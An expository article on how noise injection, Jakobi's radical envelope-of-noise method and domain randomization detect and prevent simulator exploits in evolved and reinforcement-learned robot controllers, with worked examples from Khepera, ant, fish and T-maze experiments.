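# Noise envelopes and domain randomization as tests for simulator artifacts in evolved and learned robot controllers

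## What a perturbation test can settle about a simulated robot

A robot controller is the program, usually a neural network, that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers can write one by hand or have a computer search for one by trial and error. Most such searches run in a simulator, where a crash damages nothing and thousands of robots can practise at once. Sometimes the search returns a controller that works only in the simulator, because its high score depends on a feature the real world lacks. This is called a simulator exploit. In a perturbation test, engineers check for exploits by changing the simulator, usually at random and many times, to see whether the controller still scores well.

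The older form of the method comes from evolutionary robotics, which breeds controllers by artificial selection. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, argued that even a crude simulator can produce controllers that work on a physical robot if the designer randomly varies the right parts of the simulator by the right amounts. The newer form, domain randomization, is used mainly in deep reinforcement learning. The engineer trains a controller across many simulators and draws the physical or visual parameters of each one from chosen ranges. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, trace domain randomization back to Jakobi's method.

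### Searching for a controller in simulation

Artificial evolution starts from a population of controllers, typically networks with random connection weights. Each controller drives the simulated robot through a trial, one run from a starting state to an end, and a formula called the fitness function scores the run, for instance by the distance covered without a collision. Because a controller can get lucky in one trial, an evaluation often combines the scores from several; Jakobi averages them. The program then copies the best scorers with small random changes, discards the worst, and repeats the cycle for many generations, without anyone specifying how the robot should do the task.

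A typical evolutionary run takes hundreds of thousands of trials, according to Jakobi. He cites an experiment on a physical Khepera, a wheeled robot about six centimeters across, in which learning to avoid collisions took 100 generations of 39 minutes each, or 65 hours. At that rate, a behavior that needed a thousand generations would have taken 27 days, not counting interruptions for batteries and breakdowns. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), a study of evolved robots that signal to each other, still gives the time physical trials take as the reason for working in simulation.

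Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts a single controller, called a policy. After each action the simulator returns a number, the reward, and the algorithm changes the network's weights to favor actions that led to more reward over the rest of the trial. Training on a physical robot is sometimes feasible with this method. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, had a small four-legged robot learn to walk in about an hour on real ground. But they also trained 2,304 policies in simulation, each for the equivalent of 13 hours, which would have taken one physical robot more than three years. Simulators have also become very fast. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, cite a system that trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat terrain in under four minutes by simulating thousands of copies in parallel.

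### Why the score cannot tell an exploit from a skill

No simulator copies the world exactly. The reality gap consists of the differences that make a controller behave differently on the real robot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) lists their sources: bodies that never bend, motors that respond instantly, friction reduced to a simple formula, and time divided into steps. Some errors make the simulated robot too precise. For example, a simulated Khepera may turn exactly ninety degrees every time it receives the same command, which no real wheeled robot does.

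Evolution and reinforcement learning both compare scores computed by the simulator. A controller that moves the robot forward through an error in the contact formula raises its score just as much as one that pushes properly against the ground. In early experiments by Lupu and colleagues with the Open Ant, policies earned high reward by rapidly jittering the robot's feet, which slid the simulated body forward. The physical robot could not reproduce the motion. The team repaired the simulator by hand, feeding it high-frequency motor commands and changing two settings that govern the softness and damping of contacts until the sliding stopped.

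The robotic fish in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the mechanism. The paper's fluid model has no wake, so thrust depends only on how fast the tail is moving at that instant. Thrust is proportional to the square of tail speed, and tail speed to amplitude times frequency, so halving the stroke and doubling the beat frequency leaves the modeled thrust unchanged. Real fins push water by shedding vortices, which the model leaves out. A policy that controlled the motor directly settled on a small, fast flutter, with only 44 percent of the power in its tail velocity below 4 hertz, compared with 92 percent in the recordings used to fit the model. The policy was therefore swimming in a range where nobody had checked the model. One could reasonably guess that the flutter would have failed in water, but the team never ran that policy on the physical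 fish.

The same trouble can arise in newer simulators that are neural networks trained on recordings of a robot rather than formulas written by hand. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined several, built from 10,000 recorded data points of a four-legged robot walking, none of which contained a fall. Policies trained inside the simplest network fell in at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes simulated by that network, but in all 80 episodes under physics. The networks were accurate on recordings held back from training, so they would have passed ordinary accuracy checks.

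Simulator exploits differ from two related problems: loopholes in the objective and simulator errors that count against good controllers. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator exploit in which hide-and-seek players learned to ride on top of boxes because the simulator let them apply force to themselves without touching the ground. It also describes a simulated humanoid that scored near-zero foot contact by lying down and sliding along on its hips, much as an evolved six-legged robot had flipped onto its back. Neither the sliding nor the flipping obviously needs false physics, so varying mass or friction would not necessarily remove these behaviors, which exploit what the designers asked for. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports simulator errors that counted against a good controller when simulated containers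 threw out objects that a robot had placed correctly.

### One simulator, or the average over many

A little notation makes the remedy precise. Let π stand for a controller and ξ for the list of numbers that define a simulator: masses, friction coefficients, motor delays and so on. Then J(π, ξ) is the score that controller π can expect in the simulator with parameters ξ. Muratore and colleagues write it, for reinforcement learning, as

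J(π, ξ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps of a trial, γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less, and E means the average over whatever is random within the trial, such as the starting position. In evolution the fitness of a trial takes the place of the bracket.

An ordinary search looks for the π that makes J(π, ξ₀) as large as possible, where ξ₀ is the nominal simulator, the one with every parameter at its best single estimate. Domain randomization looks for the π that maximizes an average instead:

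J(π) = E over ξ ~ p(ξ) of J(π, ξ)

The expression ξ ~ p(ξ) means that ξ is a random draw from the distribution p, which the engineer uses to specify which parameters vary and how widely. The program usually draws a new ξ at the start of each trial, keeps it fixed until the trial ends, and averages the results over as many trials as computing time allows.

Suppose controller A relies on an exploit and scores 10 where the exploit works and 1 where it does not, while controller B walks properly and scores 7 everywhere. The exploit works in the nominal simulator, so A wins there. If the exploit works in a fraction q of the random draws, A's average is 10q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 9q, which is below 7 only when q is less than two thirds. The variation therefore has to break the exploit in more than a third of the draws before the search selects B. Noise that breaks it in only one draw out of ten leaves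 A ahead, with an average of 9.1.

Variation can also miss an exploit entirely. If the exploit works at every ξ that p can produce, q equals 1 and averaging changes nothing. The fish comes close to this case. Maloney and colleagues varied their fluid coefficients by up to 20 percent in training, and the unconstrained policy still fluttered when they measured it under domain randomization. Scaling a coefficient changes how much thrust a given tail speed yields, but a flutter and a stroke of equal tail speed still yield the same thrust. A cap on how fast the controller could command the tail to beat kept the deployed fish from fluttering.

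The best score in simulation is suspect for another reason, even if the real world is just one more draw from p. A search that tries many controllers on a finite set of simulators (a set of one, if it uses only the nominal simulator) will favor those that happen to suit that set, so the winner's score there overstates how well it would do on a new draw. Muratore and colleagues call this excess the simulation optimization bias. They report that it is always optimistic and shrinks, on average, as the number of simulators grows.

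### Varying during the search and afterwards

Variation can be introduced at two points, with different effects. During the search, it changes which controllers arise. A controller that relies on something that varies between trials does well in some and badly in others, so more consistent controllers replace it. Jakobi proposes varying both the base set (the real interactions that the simulator models) and the implementation aspects (the simulator's features with no real counterpart) during the search. But Jakobi expects that reliably good controllers will fail to evolve if the variation is too large, and an engineer cannot immediately tell whether a run failed because of the variation or because the task was too hard.

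Variation applied to a finished controller tests it without changing it. The engineer fixes π and measures J(π, ξ) as ξ varies, which can reveal problems that randomized training missed. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) trained walking policies with ordinary domain randomization, then ran them in a simulator with a joint stiffness that training had not included. The policies from two of the three training runs collapsed, and the policy from the third did not move forward. A good average over the training draws had been weak evidence of robustness, because the search had selected each policy for that average.

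A drop in score also needs interpreting. It shows that the controller depended on whatever the engineer changed, but some dependence is legitimate. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics*, moved a pair of evolved controllers from a flat, two-dimensional simulator to a three-dimensional one with friction and collisions. One robot reached the food in 1 of 30 runs and the other in none. Part of the early trouble came from how the controllers' outputs were converted into wheel movements. The old simulator turned the robots on the spot, while the first version of the new one kept them rolling forward through every turn. A real two-wheeled robot can turn on the spot, so a controller can legitimately rely on doing so.

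### What counts as transfer

Any verdict on these tests depends on what counts as success on the real robot. The stricter standard requires the real robot to earn a similar score to the simulated one or move in a recognizably similar way. Aljalbout and colleagues express the score version as a performance gap, the absolute difference between a policy's expected score in simulation and in reality. The looser standard, which Jakobi adopts, requires only that the robot perform the task for which its controller evolved. By this standard, a controller evolved to steer toward a target succeeds if the real robot steers toward the target.

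A policy that stands still in both simulation and reality has a performance gap of zero but is useless. A policy can also be useful even when the robot behaves differently from its simulation. In an outdoor pool, the fish's deployed policy reached 11 of 22 stationary targets to within five centimeters, although its motor behaved very little like the simulated motor and its tail moved differently (62 percent of the real tail's velocity power was below 4 hertz, compared with 97 percent in simulation).

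Lupu and colleagues ran ten policies, all trained without randomization, on the physical Open Ant for about ten minutes each. All ten walked in the right direction, so a controller can meet the looser standard without any variation in training, at least after someone has found and fixed the worst fault by hand. But the fastest policy in simulation was only sixth fastest on the physical robot. Some of the change in ranking may be luck, since the power cable tangled more with some policies than with others. If it is not luck, simulation could be used to predict that these policies would walk, but not to choose among them.

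The looser standard matters most to someone who wants a working robot, and it is the natural one for judging a perturbation test. The stricter one is still useful for diagnosis, because a robot that succeeds by an unexpected movement has succeeded for reasons the simulator did not capture. Under either standard, the practical question is when varying a simulator separates behavior that would survive in the real world from behavior that depends on the simulator's mistakes, and how much variation that takes. In the example with controllers A and B, the answer was more than a third of the draws, but we could work that out only because we knew the exploit's payoff and weak points in advance. A practitioner knows neither. In a survey of work up to November 2026, He and Xu report that engineers still set the ranges largely by experience.

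## Matching simulated noise to the real robot

The obvious first fix for a simulator that repeats every movement exactly is to add random error to the sensors and motors. This within-trial noise changes from one step of a trial to the next, as it does on a physical robot. It is harder to decide how much to add, and the natural starting point is the amount the real robot shows. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) evolved controllers for the Khepera robot in simulation with no noise, with the noise they had measured on the robot, and with twice that amount. The measured level gave the closest match between simulation and reality. Two of the failed controllers are just as informative, because one failed from too little noise in its simulator and the other from too much.

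### Measuring the noise

The Khepera has eight infrared sensors, six at the front and two at the back. Each one shines infrared light and measures how much bounces off nearby objects, and its receiver can also measure the ordinary light in the room. Jakobi and colleagues started from elementary physics. For each infrared sensor their simulator traced ten rays, spread over 180 degrees, and added up what came back along each:

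I = Σ cos θᵢ (a/dᵢ² + b)

Here dᵢ is the distance along ray i to the nearest object, θᵢ is the angle at which the ray leaves the sensor, and a and b are constants that the physics does not determine. The team then took readings from the real robot in known situations and chose the constants that fitted them best (a = 3515.0 and b = −91.4). These measurements also gave the noise level, since a real sensor's readings vary slightly even when nothing around it moves.

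For the motors, they connected the robot to a computer by cable and logged the speed and position of the wheels as it drove. Noise in the axle and unevenness in the floor make a wheel's real speed fluctuate around the commanded speed, and a circuit continually corrects the difference. The simulator included a version of that circuit.

Noise then entered in a simple form. If m is the value that the equations predict and σ is the measured standard deviation, meaning the typical size of the random error, the simulated value is

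s = m + kσε

where ε is a random number from a roughly bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Setting k to 0, 1 or 2 gives the experiment's three conditions: no noise, observed noise and double noise. The model left out differences between individual sensors and the detailed shape of each sensor's noise.

### Three noise levels, thirty runs

In the obstacle-avoidance task, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a 50 cm by 50 cm arena containing four cardboard cylinders. The fitness function was F = V(1 − √D), where V is the sum of the wheel speeds over the trial and D is the absolute value of the summed difference between the left and right wheel speeds. Left and right turns cancel out in D, so the formula favors a robot that turns both ways over one that always turns the same way. In the light-seeking task, the robot started at one end of a larger arena,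 facing a random direction, and scored higher the closer it stayed to a desk lamp at the other end.

Jakobi and colleagues ran evolution five times for each task at each noise level, for a total of thirty runs. Each run began with 64 random networks and made 1,000 evaluations, each the average of two trials of 20 simulated seconds. One run therefore covered about 11 hours of robot time, which a workstation of the day simulated in an hour or less.

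They then put the evolved controllers on the real Khepera and gave each one two scores out of ten. The behavior score rated how robust the controller was in simulation and how close it came to an ideal strategy. The correspondence score rated how closely the real robot's behavior matched the simulated robot's. Each figure below is the average of five runs.

| Noise in the simulator | Obstacle avoidance: correspondence | Obstacle avoidance: behavior | Light seeking: correspondence | Light seeking: behavior |
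|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Observed | 8 | 6 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

Controllers evolved with observed noise did best on every measure. The mismatches between simulation and reality were mostly in the expected direction. Seven of the ten controllers evolved without noise moved more noisily on the real robot than in simulation. Of the ten evolved with double noise, five moved less noisily on the real robot and four were less responsive. The tenth, a light seeker, was much noisier in reality, for a reason explained below.

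Noise affected the quality of behavior in a different way. Without noise, evolution tended to produce brittle strategies that scored well from some starting positions and badly from others. With only two trials per evaluation, such a controller could easily get two good starts and survive. Moderate noise helped because it made the brittle strategies fail more often. Double noise brought the problem back, since the same controller could earn very different scores in two otherwise identical evaluations. Jakobi and colleagues thought it was probably a coincidence that one noise level was best for both quality and correspondence. That seems right, because the level that gives the best behavior should depend on how many trials the designer averages, while the robot's own noise does not.

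### A controller that needed exact turns

One obstacle avoider that evolved in a simulator without noise circled the arena forever. Without randomness, a robot makes exactly the same movement whenever it meets the same situation, and this one always turned exactly ninety degrees. Four turns brought it back to its original heading, so it settled into a steady lap around the room. It scored well even though its network was blind on one side, because the blindness mattered little on this repeating route.

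The real Khepera never turned by exactly ninety degrees, and small errors add up over a lap. If each turn were off by a random three degrees or so, the robot's heading would typically be about 13 degrees out after twenty turns. The robot could not settle into its route, and it eventually hit objects because its network could not detect them on one side.

Within-trial noise works well against this kind of simulator exploit. The strategy depends on perfect repetition, which even modest motor noise destroys in every trial. In terms of the earlier example with controllers A and B, the noise breaks the exploit in nearly all draws, so a controller that can see on both sides has a clear advantage.

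### A controller that needed extra noise

Less obviously, a controller can also fail when the simulation has too much noise. One light seeker evolved with double noise performed almost perfectly in simulation, though a little noisily, but was useless on the real robot. It jittered from side to side, moved slowly toward the lamp, and sometimes backed away from it into the rear wall.

The controller used a classic design for steering toward light, with a light sensor on each side driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the lamp is to the left, the left sensor receives more light and speeds up the right wheel, which turns the robot left. When the robot faced the lamp directly, however, both sensors received only a little light. The network divided each input into bands, and a reading in the lowest band gave the wheel no forward drive. With little noise, the two sensors never left the lowest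 band at the same time, so the robot swung from side to side without advancing. Double noise occasionally pushed both readings out of that band together, and both wheels then drove the robot forward.

A made-up example shows how sharply this depends on the noise level. Suppose the edge of the band lies two real standard deviations above the average reading, and the errors of the two sensors are independent. On the real robot, each sensor crosses the edge in about 2.3 percent of steps, and both cross it in about one step in 2,000. If the simulator doubles the noise, the edge is one standard deviation away, so each sensor crosses it in about 16 percent of steps, and both in about one step in 40. The simulator updated ten times a second, so a 20-second trial had 200 steps. The simulated robot would get about five forward pushes per trial, and the real robot about one push in ten trials.

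A controller can therefore come to rely on constant noise as it can on any other feature of the simulator, because the typical size of the errors stays the same even though individual errors are unpredictable. In the notation of the previous section, σ is one of the numbers in ξ. The average inside J(π, ξ) already covers the random errors within a trial, so a search that uses the same σ throughout is still a search in one simulator, however large σ is. Jakobi later varied doubtful features from one trial to the next, which makes them harder to rely on.

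A controller can also come to depend on simulated noise that matches the real robot's. A light seeker evolved with observed noise, for example, could depend on random pushes, which the real robot's noise would produce at about the same rate. The controller would then meet the looser standard of transfer, but only as long as the robot's noise stayed near the level that the designers had measured.

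### How strong the evidence is

Five runs per condition is a small sample. On the published correspondence scores, a t-test of no noise against observed noise gives a p-value of about 0.08 for each task, which is weak evidence. Pooling the two tasks gives about 0.01 for that comparison and about 0.02 for observed against double noise, so the advantage of observed noise is probably real. The advantage in behavior quality is weaker and could well be chance. There is no sign that double noise was better or worse than no noise, with pooled correspondence averages of 6.1 and 5.9. For light seeking, double noise scored below no noise only because the judges gave the one jittering controller a 2, while the other four averaged 6.25.

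The researchers also scored the controllers subjectively, and they do not report hiding the noise level from themselves while scoring. Correspondence measures how closely real behavior resembled simulated behavior, which is closer to the stricter standard of transfer than to the looser one. The obstacle avoider that relied on exact turns received a 5 for correspondence because it behaved broadly as it had in simulation, even though it kept hitting things. Counting collisions or arrivals at the lamp would have been a better test of whether the controllers worked. The two exploits are better evidence than the averages because the researchers could explain how each controller worked and why it failed on the real robot.

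Jakobi and colleagues also wanted to examine the bolder envelope-of-noise conjecture. Husbands and Harvey had proposed in 1992 that designers might add more noise than they measured on the robot, to blur the simulator's errors. A controller that worked despite the extra uncertainty might then also work in the real world. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992) similarly suggested in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* that a noise-tolerant network could tolerate the differences between simulation and reality as a form of noise, provided they were not too big.

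The 1995 paper reports only inconclusive support for the conjecture. Controllers transferred well from a simulator that ignored differences between sensors and used a crude noise distribution, perhaps because the noise compensated for those omissions. But controllers did best with only the measured amount of noise and worse with extra noise. The experiment also lacked a more accurate simulator for comparison, so its results cannot separate the benefit of blurring simulator errors from the benefit of copying the robot's noise correctly. No condition had noise between one and two times the observed level, where a modest envelope would lie.

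The light seeker illustrates another difficulty with the conjecture. Noise that averages to zero does not correct a value that is wrong on average. If the simulator sets a sensor's average reading ten units too high, noise spreads the readings around that wrong value, and a controller that can average over many steps may still learn to depend on it.

Jakobi and colleagues had trouble simulating the interference between the Khepera's infrared and ordinary light sensing, and they expected their measurement-based approach to become less practical as interactions between robot and environment grew more complex. They thought such cases would still require evolution on real robots.

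### Noise that sensors share

A standard deviation describes only the size of the noise. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, tested whether the errors of neighboring sensors are independent, as simulators usually assumed. Two light sensors an inch apart, on separate circuit boards with separate batteries, often rose and fell together. Their readings were 98 percent correlated in a darkened room, 85 percent with a bulb two feet away, and only 5 percent with the bulb one foot away. The readings also varied more in dim light than in bright light, so a single measured noise level would have been wrong in one condition or the other.

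To fix this, Meeden added two random errors to each simulated sensor's base reading, one shared by the whole group of sensors and one specific to that sensor. Changing the proportions of the two errors changes the correlation between sensors while the overall amount of noise stays the same. Correlation would matter to the light seeker above. If the errors of its two sensors were perfectly correlated, both would cross the edge of the band together in 2.3 percent of steps at the real noise level, nearly as often as independent sensors do at double the noise.

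Meeden compared the two kinds of noise by evolving networks to keep a Khepera pointed at a light, ten times with each noise model. At an overall noise level of 5 percent, the best controllers from each model did about equally well in simulation, and their performance dropped sharply on the real robot. The drop was larger with independent noise, but not significantly so. A significant difference appeared only after further evolution on the real robot, when average fitness was 0.795 for controllers that had started with partly shared noise and 0.763 for those that had started with independent noise. At 10 percent noise, the two models performed similarly.

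The final averages were also better with 5 percent noise than with 10 percent under both models, and Meeden took this as a sign that 5 percent was closer to the real level. Meeden was inferring the noise level from performance, having assumed the two levels and measured the correlations on different hardware from the Khepera. Meeden also concluded from earlier work, including the 1995 experiment, that too much noise is better than too little, because a search may exploit false regularities in a simulator with too little noise. The 1995 scores give that advice little support. Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, still found that designers had no established way to choose suitable ranges of variation, including variation from sensor noise.

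### Sampled sensors and very noisy simulators

Miglino, Lund and Nolfi (1995), in *Evolving mobile robots in simulated and real environments*, built their simulator from readings sampled through the real robot's sensors. They found that a form of noise they called conservative narrowed the performance gap between simulation and reality, and that a few more generations on the real robot could make up for a remaining loss. The 2017 experiments in *Evolutionary online behaviour learning and adaptation in real robots* also combined sampled sensor readings with this kind of noise. Sampling avoids errors in the sensor equations, but it requires enough readings at each position to show how much they vary. Jakobi and colleagues suspected that an earlier Khepera study had taken too few, and preferred to fit equations to large amounts of data.

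In *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity*, Seth (1998) makes the best case for large amounts of noise. Seth evolved a simulated Khepera to explore an arena and return to a charging area, marked by black paint and a light, before its battery ran out. Controllers from a very noisy simulator evolved faster than those from a nearly noise-free one, and only they transferred consistently to the real robot. The low-noise controllers had learned to drive straight and turn at walls, which happened to bring them back to the charger in a predictable arena. When Seth removed the light or the black paint in simulation, they behaved as before. The high-noise controllers circled when the light was missing and searched around where the paint had been, so they were evidently using both.

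This seems to conflict with the 1995 result, in which doubling the noise made things worse. The results probably differ partly because Seth averaged twelve trials per evaluation instead of two, so a good controller was less likely to be eliminated by bad luck. Another difference is that Seth's noisy simulator varied the arena size, the angle over which the light sensors responded and the noise levels from one trial to the next, as well as disturbing the sensors and movements within each trial. The low-noise simulator had no variation of this kind between trials, so it is impossible to tell from the comparison how much of the benefit came from the noise within trials.

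## Varying between trials what the simulator gets wrong or makes up

To keep controllers from relying on constant noise, as the light seeker that needed a doubled noise level did, Jakobi changed the simulator itself at the start of each trial. The simulated world then differs slightly from trial to trial, so a controller can score well consistently only by using what those worlds have in common.

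Jakobi called this the radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis. Unlike the older envelope-of-noise conjecture, it also calls for randomizing whatever the designer has made up.

### What a controller can safely rely on

A simulator omits most of the world and models the rest slightly inaccurately. Jakobi treats omissions and inaccuracies as separate problems with different remedies.

A simulator can safely leave out anything the controller doesn't need. The color of a wall, for example, makes no difference to a robot that senses only by sonar. A designer can therefore model only the few interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the task requires. Jakobi calls these interactions the base set. For a wheeled robot, they might include how the wheels respond to motor commands and how an infrared sensor responds to a nearby wall.

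The simulator has to supply a value for every sensor at every step, even where the designer has modeled nothing. The designer fills these gaps with arbitrary numbers, and controllers can learn to use them as readily as the modeled values. Jakobi calls such features implementation aspects. Some are deliberate shortcuts, but others are easy to overlook. For example, a designer may know only that a sensor returns a value between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. The designer must still choose how the program generates particular values, such as a constant 7 or a new random number at each step. The limits come from the real sensor, but the designer has invented the pattern of values between them.

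A controller that relies only on the base set is base set exclusive. It would work on the real robot if the designer had modeled the base set perfectly, because none of the remaining differences would affect it. Real models contain errors, so the controller must also be base set robust, meaning that it tolerates those errors. Some tasks leave plenty of room for error. Jakobi compares them to firing a shotgun at a barn door from five paces, where an aim a meter off still hits. Controllers that constantly correct themselves from their sensor readings also tend to tolerate more error than those that follow a fixed sequence of movements.

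A controller with both properties should transfer, since the definitions rule out most of the ways it could fail. The debatable claim is that designers can obtain such controllers by varying the simulator, without understanding how any of the evolved networks work.

### Why each random draw must last a whole trial

The method depends on scoring each controller by its average over several trials. When a made-up feature changes between those trials, a controller that ignores it scores higher on average than one that works only when the feature has a certain value. The same reasoning applies to errors in the base set. If the simulated wheels run a little fast in one trial and a little slow in the next, selection favors controllers that cope with both, and these are more likely to cope with the real wheels too.

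Varying everything doubtful between trials is a much stronger test than adding a lot of noise to it at every step, although per-step noise is simpler. Suppose a trial has 150 steps and the simulator adds a random error with a typical size of 50 units to a sensor reading. If it draws a new error at every step, the errors largely cancel, and the sensor's average over the trial is typically off by only about 4 units (50 divided by the square root of 150). The sensor's average error is therefore nearly the same in every trial. If the simulator draws one error and keeps it for the whole trial, the sensor is typically off by 50 units throughout, and a controller that needs accurate readings cannot average the error out.

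Jakobi keeps ordinary noise within trials because real sensors and motors are noisy. But the strength of that noise counts as part of the base set, so it should also change from one trial to the next. A light seeker that needed doubled noise would then have stalled in every trial with less noise.

### Two sizes of variation

The designer wants controllers to ignore made-up features but to use the base set, so the two call for different amounts of variation.

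Jakobi recommends varying implementation aspects enough that, in practice, controllers can score reliably only by ignoring them. Ideally, the different versions of a made-up feature would have nothing in common that a controller could use. Jakobi admits that this is hard to achieve but thinks it is rarely necessary, because controllers that ignore a very unreliable feature will evolve much more easily than controllers that exploit a subtle regularity in it. This assumption seems reasonable for features that vary a great deal. In the March 1997 version of the paper, Jakobi adds that controllers do not need to encounter every possible case and learn to handle each one.

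Variation in the base set has to be smaller. If the wheels responded to commands completely differently in every trial, few controllers could learn to steer. The variation needs to cover the model's likely errors, and Jakobi suggests that designers set the amount according to how inaccurate they think the model is.

On this account, a minimal simulation models only the base set, as simply as possible, and randomizes everything else. The designer can use a cruder model by adding more variation to cover its errors, but this makes the task harder to learn. If the task becomes too hard, evolution fails to produce a reliable controller, and the designer finds out in simulation instead of on the real robot. This early warning is valuable, but it covers only the errors that the designer has varied. Evolution in a minimal simulation also can't discover useful features of the world that the designer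 never thought of, whereas evolution on a physical robot could.

### The method in seven steps

Jakobi, in *Running Across the Reality Gap*, a 1998 paper on an eight-legged robot, sets out the procedure as a guide. In brief:

1. Define the behavior and the conditions in which the robot must perform it.
2. Identify the real features and processes that matter to the behavior. These form the base set.
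3. Model how those features interact and how they respond to the controller's commands.
4. Model enough of their effect on the sensors for the controller to be able to succeed.
5. Design a fitness test, with enough trials, that gives top scores only to controllers that perform the behavior reliably.
6. Vary the implementation aspects between trials until controllers have to ignore them to score reliably.
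7. Vary the base set between trials by enough to cover the model's errors, but not so much that reliable controllers fail to evolve.

The models in steps 3 and 4 need to be accurate only while the robot is behaving successfully. For example, the simulator for the eight-legged robot did not model what happens when legs clash, since a robot whose legs clash is already walking badly. This shortcut saves a lot of work, but it is safe only if the fitness test gives a low score to any behavior in the unmodeled region. If the made-up physics there let a robot score well by tangling its legs, the shortcut would create a simulator exploit.

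### A T-maze made from two corridors

Jakobi's first test of the method used a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. The robot drives up the stem of the T and passes through a beam of light shining from one side. At the junction, it must turn toward the side the light came from. It has left the light behind by then, so the network normally needs some form of memory.

The simulator consisted of about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers. Its base set left out the junction and covered only three things: how the robot moves in response to motor commands, how its infrared sensors respond to the walls of a long straight corridor, and how its light sensors respond to bright light and to ordinary room light.

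Jakobi could leave the junction out of the simulation because the Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about eight centimeters, so almost anywhere in a T-maze the robot gets the same readings as it would in an endless straight corridor. The simulated robot began in one corridor, where it passed the light. After it had traveled a certain distance, the program moved it to the middle of a second corridor and turned it by ninety degrees. The robot then had a wall in front of it and open space to its left and right, as it would at a real junction.

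Behind the robot, however, the simulation was wrong. The real maze has an opening there, where the stem joins the crossbar, but the simulated second corridor had a solid wall. A controller might have learned to use that wall, for instance to judge its position before turning. Jakobi therefore varied between trials the infrared readings from the false section of wall and from about five centimeters on either side of it. In some trials the sensors returned their maximum value there, in others a low value, and in others random values.

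The mixture is important because random readings in every trial would have made the flickering a reliable sign that the robot had reached the junction. A controller could have learned to turn when its rear sensors started to flicker, and it would then have failed to turn in the real maze, where that flickering would not occur.

The simulator made these draws at the start of each trial:

| Feature | Values | Jakobi's category |
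|---|---|---|
| Infrared readings near the missing junction | maximum, low or random | implementation aspect |
| Side of the light | left or right | implementation aspect |
| Corridor width | 13 to 23 cm | implementation aspect |
| Starting angle | up to 22.5 degrees either side of straight ahead | implementation aspect |
| Length of the lit stretch | 2 to 12 cm | implementation aspect |
| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm | implementation aspect |
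| Offset to wheel speed | −1 to +1 cm/s | base set |
| Far limit of the infrared response | 7.1 to 10.1 cm | base set |
| Near limit of the infrared response | 4.1 to 6.1 cm | base set |

Some of these ranges prevent an obvious shortcut. If the first corridor were always 50 cm long, a network could drive for a fixed time and then turn without sensing the junction. Because the length varies, a robot moving at its top speed of 8 cm/s reaches the end of the corridor after anywhere from 5 to 7.5 seconds, so a fixed timer would often make it turn at the wrong time.

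The categories are looser than the definitions suggest. Jakobi lists corridor width and the side of the light as implementation aspects, although real corridors do have widths and the controller must respond to the side the light is on. Varying these values between trials prevents a controller from relying on any one value. The controller can still sense the actual value during a trial and act on it, and the whole task in the case of the light is to do so.

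Each simulated infrared sensor returned its maximum value if the wall was closer than the near limit, zero if it was beyond the far limit, and a value that fell linearly with distance in between. (The formula in the March 1997 version has fixed numbers in its sloping part where the two varied limits should appear, so the description is the better guide for anyone rebuilding the simulator.) The program measured all distances from the center of the robot, with a rough correction because each sensor detects objects across a wide arc. At every step it also added a random error of up to 50 units to each reading, on a scale that ran to 1,024, which roughly matched the noise of the real sensors.

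An offset of only 1 cm/s had a large effect. In the worst case, with one wheel running fast by that amount and the other slow, a robot commanded to drive straight would turn about 22 degrees per second. At top speed in the narrowest corridor, it would hit a wall after roughly 12 cm. The first corridor was at least 40 cm long, so a network could score reliably only by using its sensors to steer.

### Sixty trials in a real maze

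The controllers were networks of ten neurons, with the left half a mirror image of the right. In each trial, a network scored the distance it traveled plus a bonus of 100 if it turned the correct way. Its fitness was its average score over ten trials, each lasting 15 simulated seconds. A network that always turned left would earn the bonus in all ten trials by luck about once in a thousand evaluations. To limit the effect of this luck, the program retested both parents every time they produced offspring.

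Evolution consistently produced networks that scored close to the maximum within about 1,000 generations. Those generations would have taken more than 17 months on a real robot, but a workstation simulated them in about four hours.

Jakobi then put one of these networks on a real Khepera and ran 60 consecutive trials, 20 each in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. The light came from the left in half the trials and from the right in the rest. The robot turned the correct way in all 60, usually along a nearly ideal path. Sixty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5 percent, so the controller was reliable.

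The narrowest simulated corridor was 13 cm wide, so the 20 successes in the 11 cm corridor show that the network could work outside the range of widths on which it had evolved. Its sensor readings may still have been familiar, however. When a robot with average infrared limits is in the middle of an 11 cm corridor, a sensor facing the wall returns about 89 percent of its maximum. In a 13 cm corridor, a simulated robot with both limits at their highest would get about 90 percent. Varying the simulated sensors had therefore partly covered the effect of a narrower corridor. The real robot still had to steer through a tighter space, with only 2.6 cm of clearance on each side.

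The experiment provides good evidence that a very crude simulator can produce a working controller, but much weaker evidence that the variation was responsible. Jakobi reports no control run in which the corridor, wheels and sensors stayed the same in every trial. Networks evolved that way might have timed their turns and failed in the real maze, or they might have steered by their sensors and done just as well. The real trials also tested only one network, so they give little evidence of how often the method produces a good one. A proper comparison would require evolving several networks with the variation and several without it, then running all of them in the same real maze.

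Jakobi also tested the method on a camera-guided robot suspended from a gantry, and later on the eight-legged walker.

### Features that nobody thought to vary

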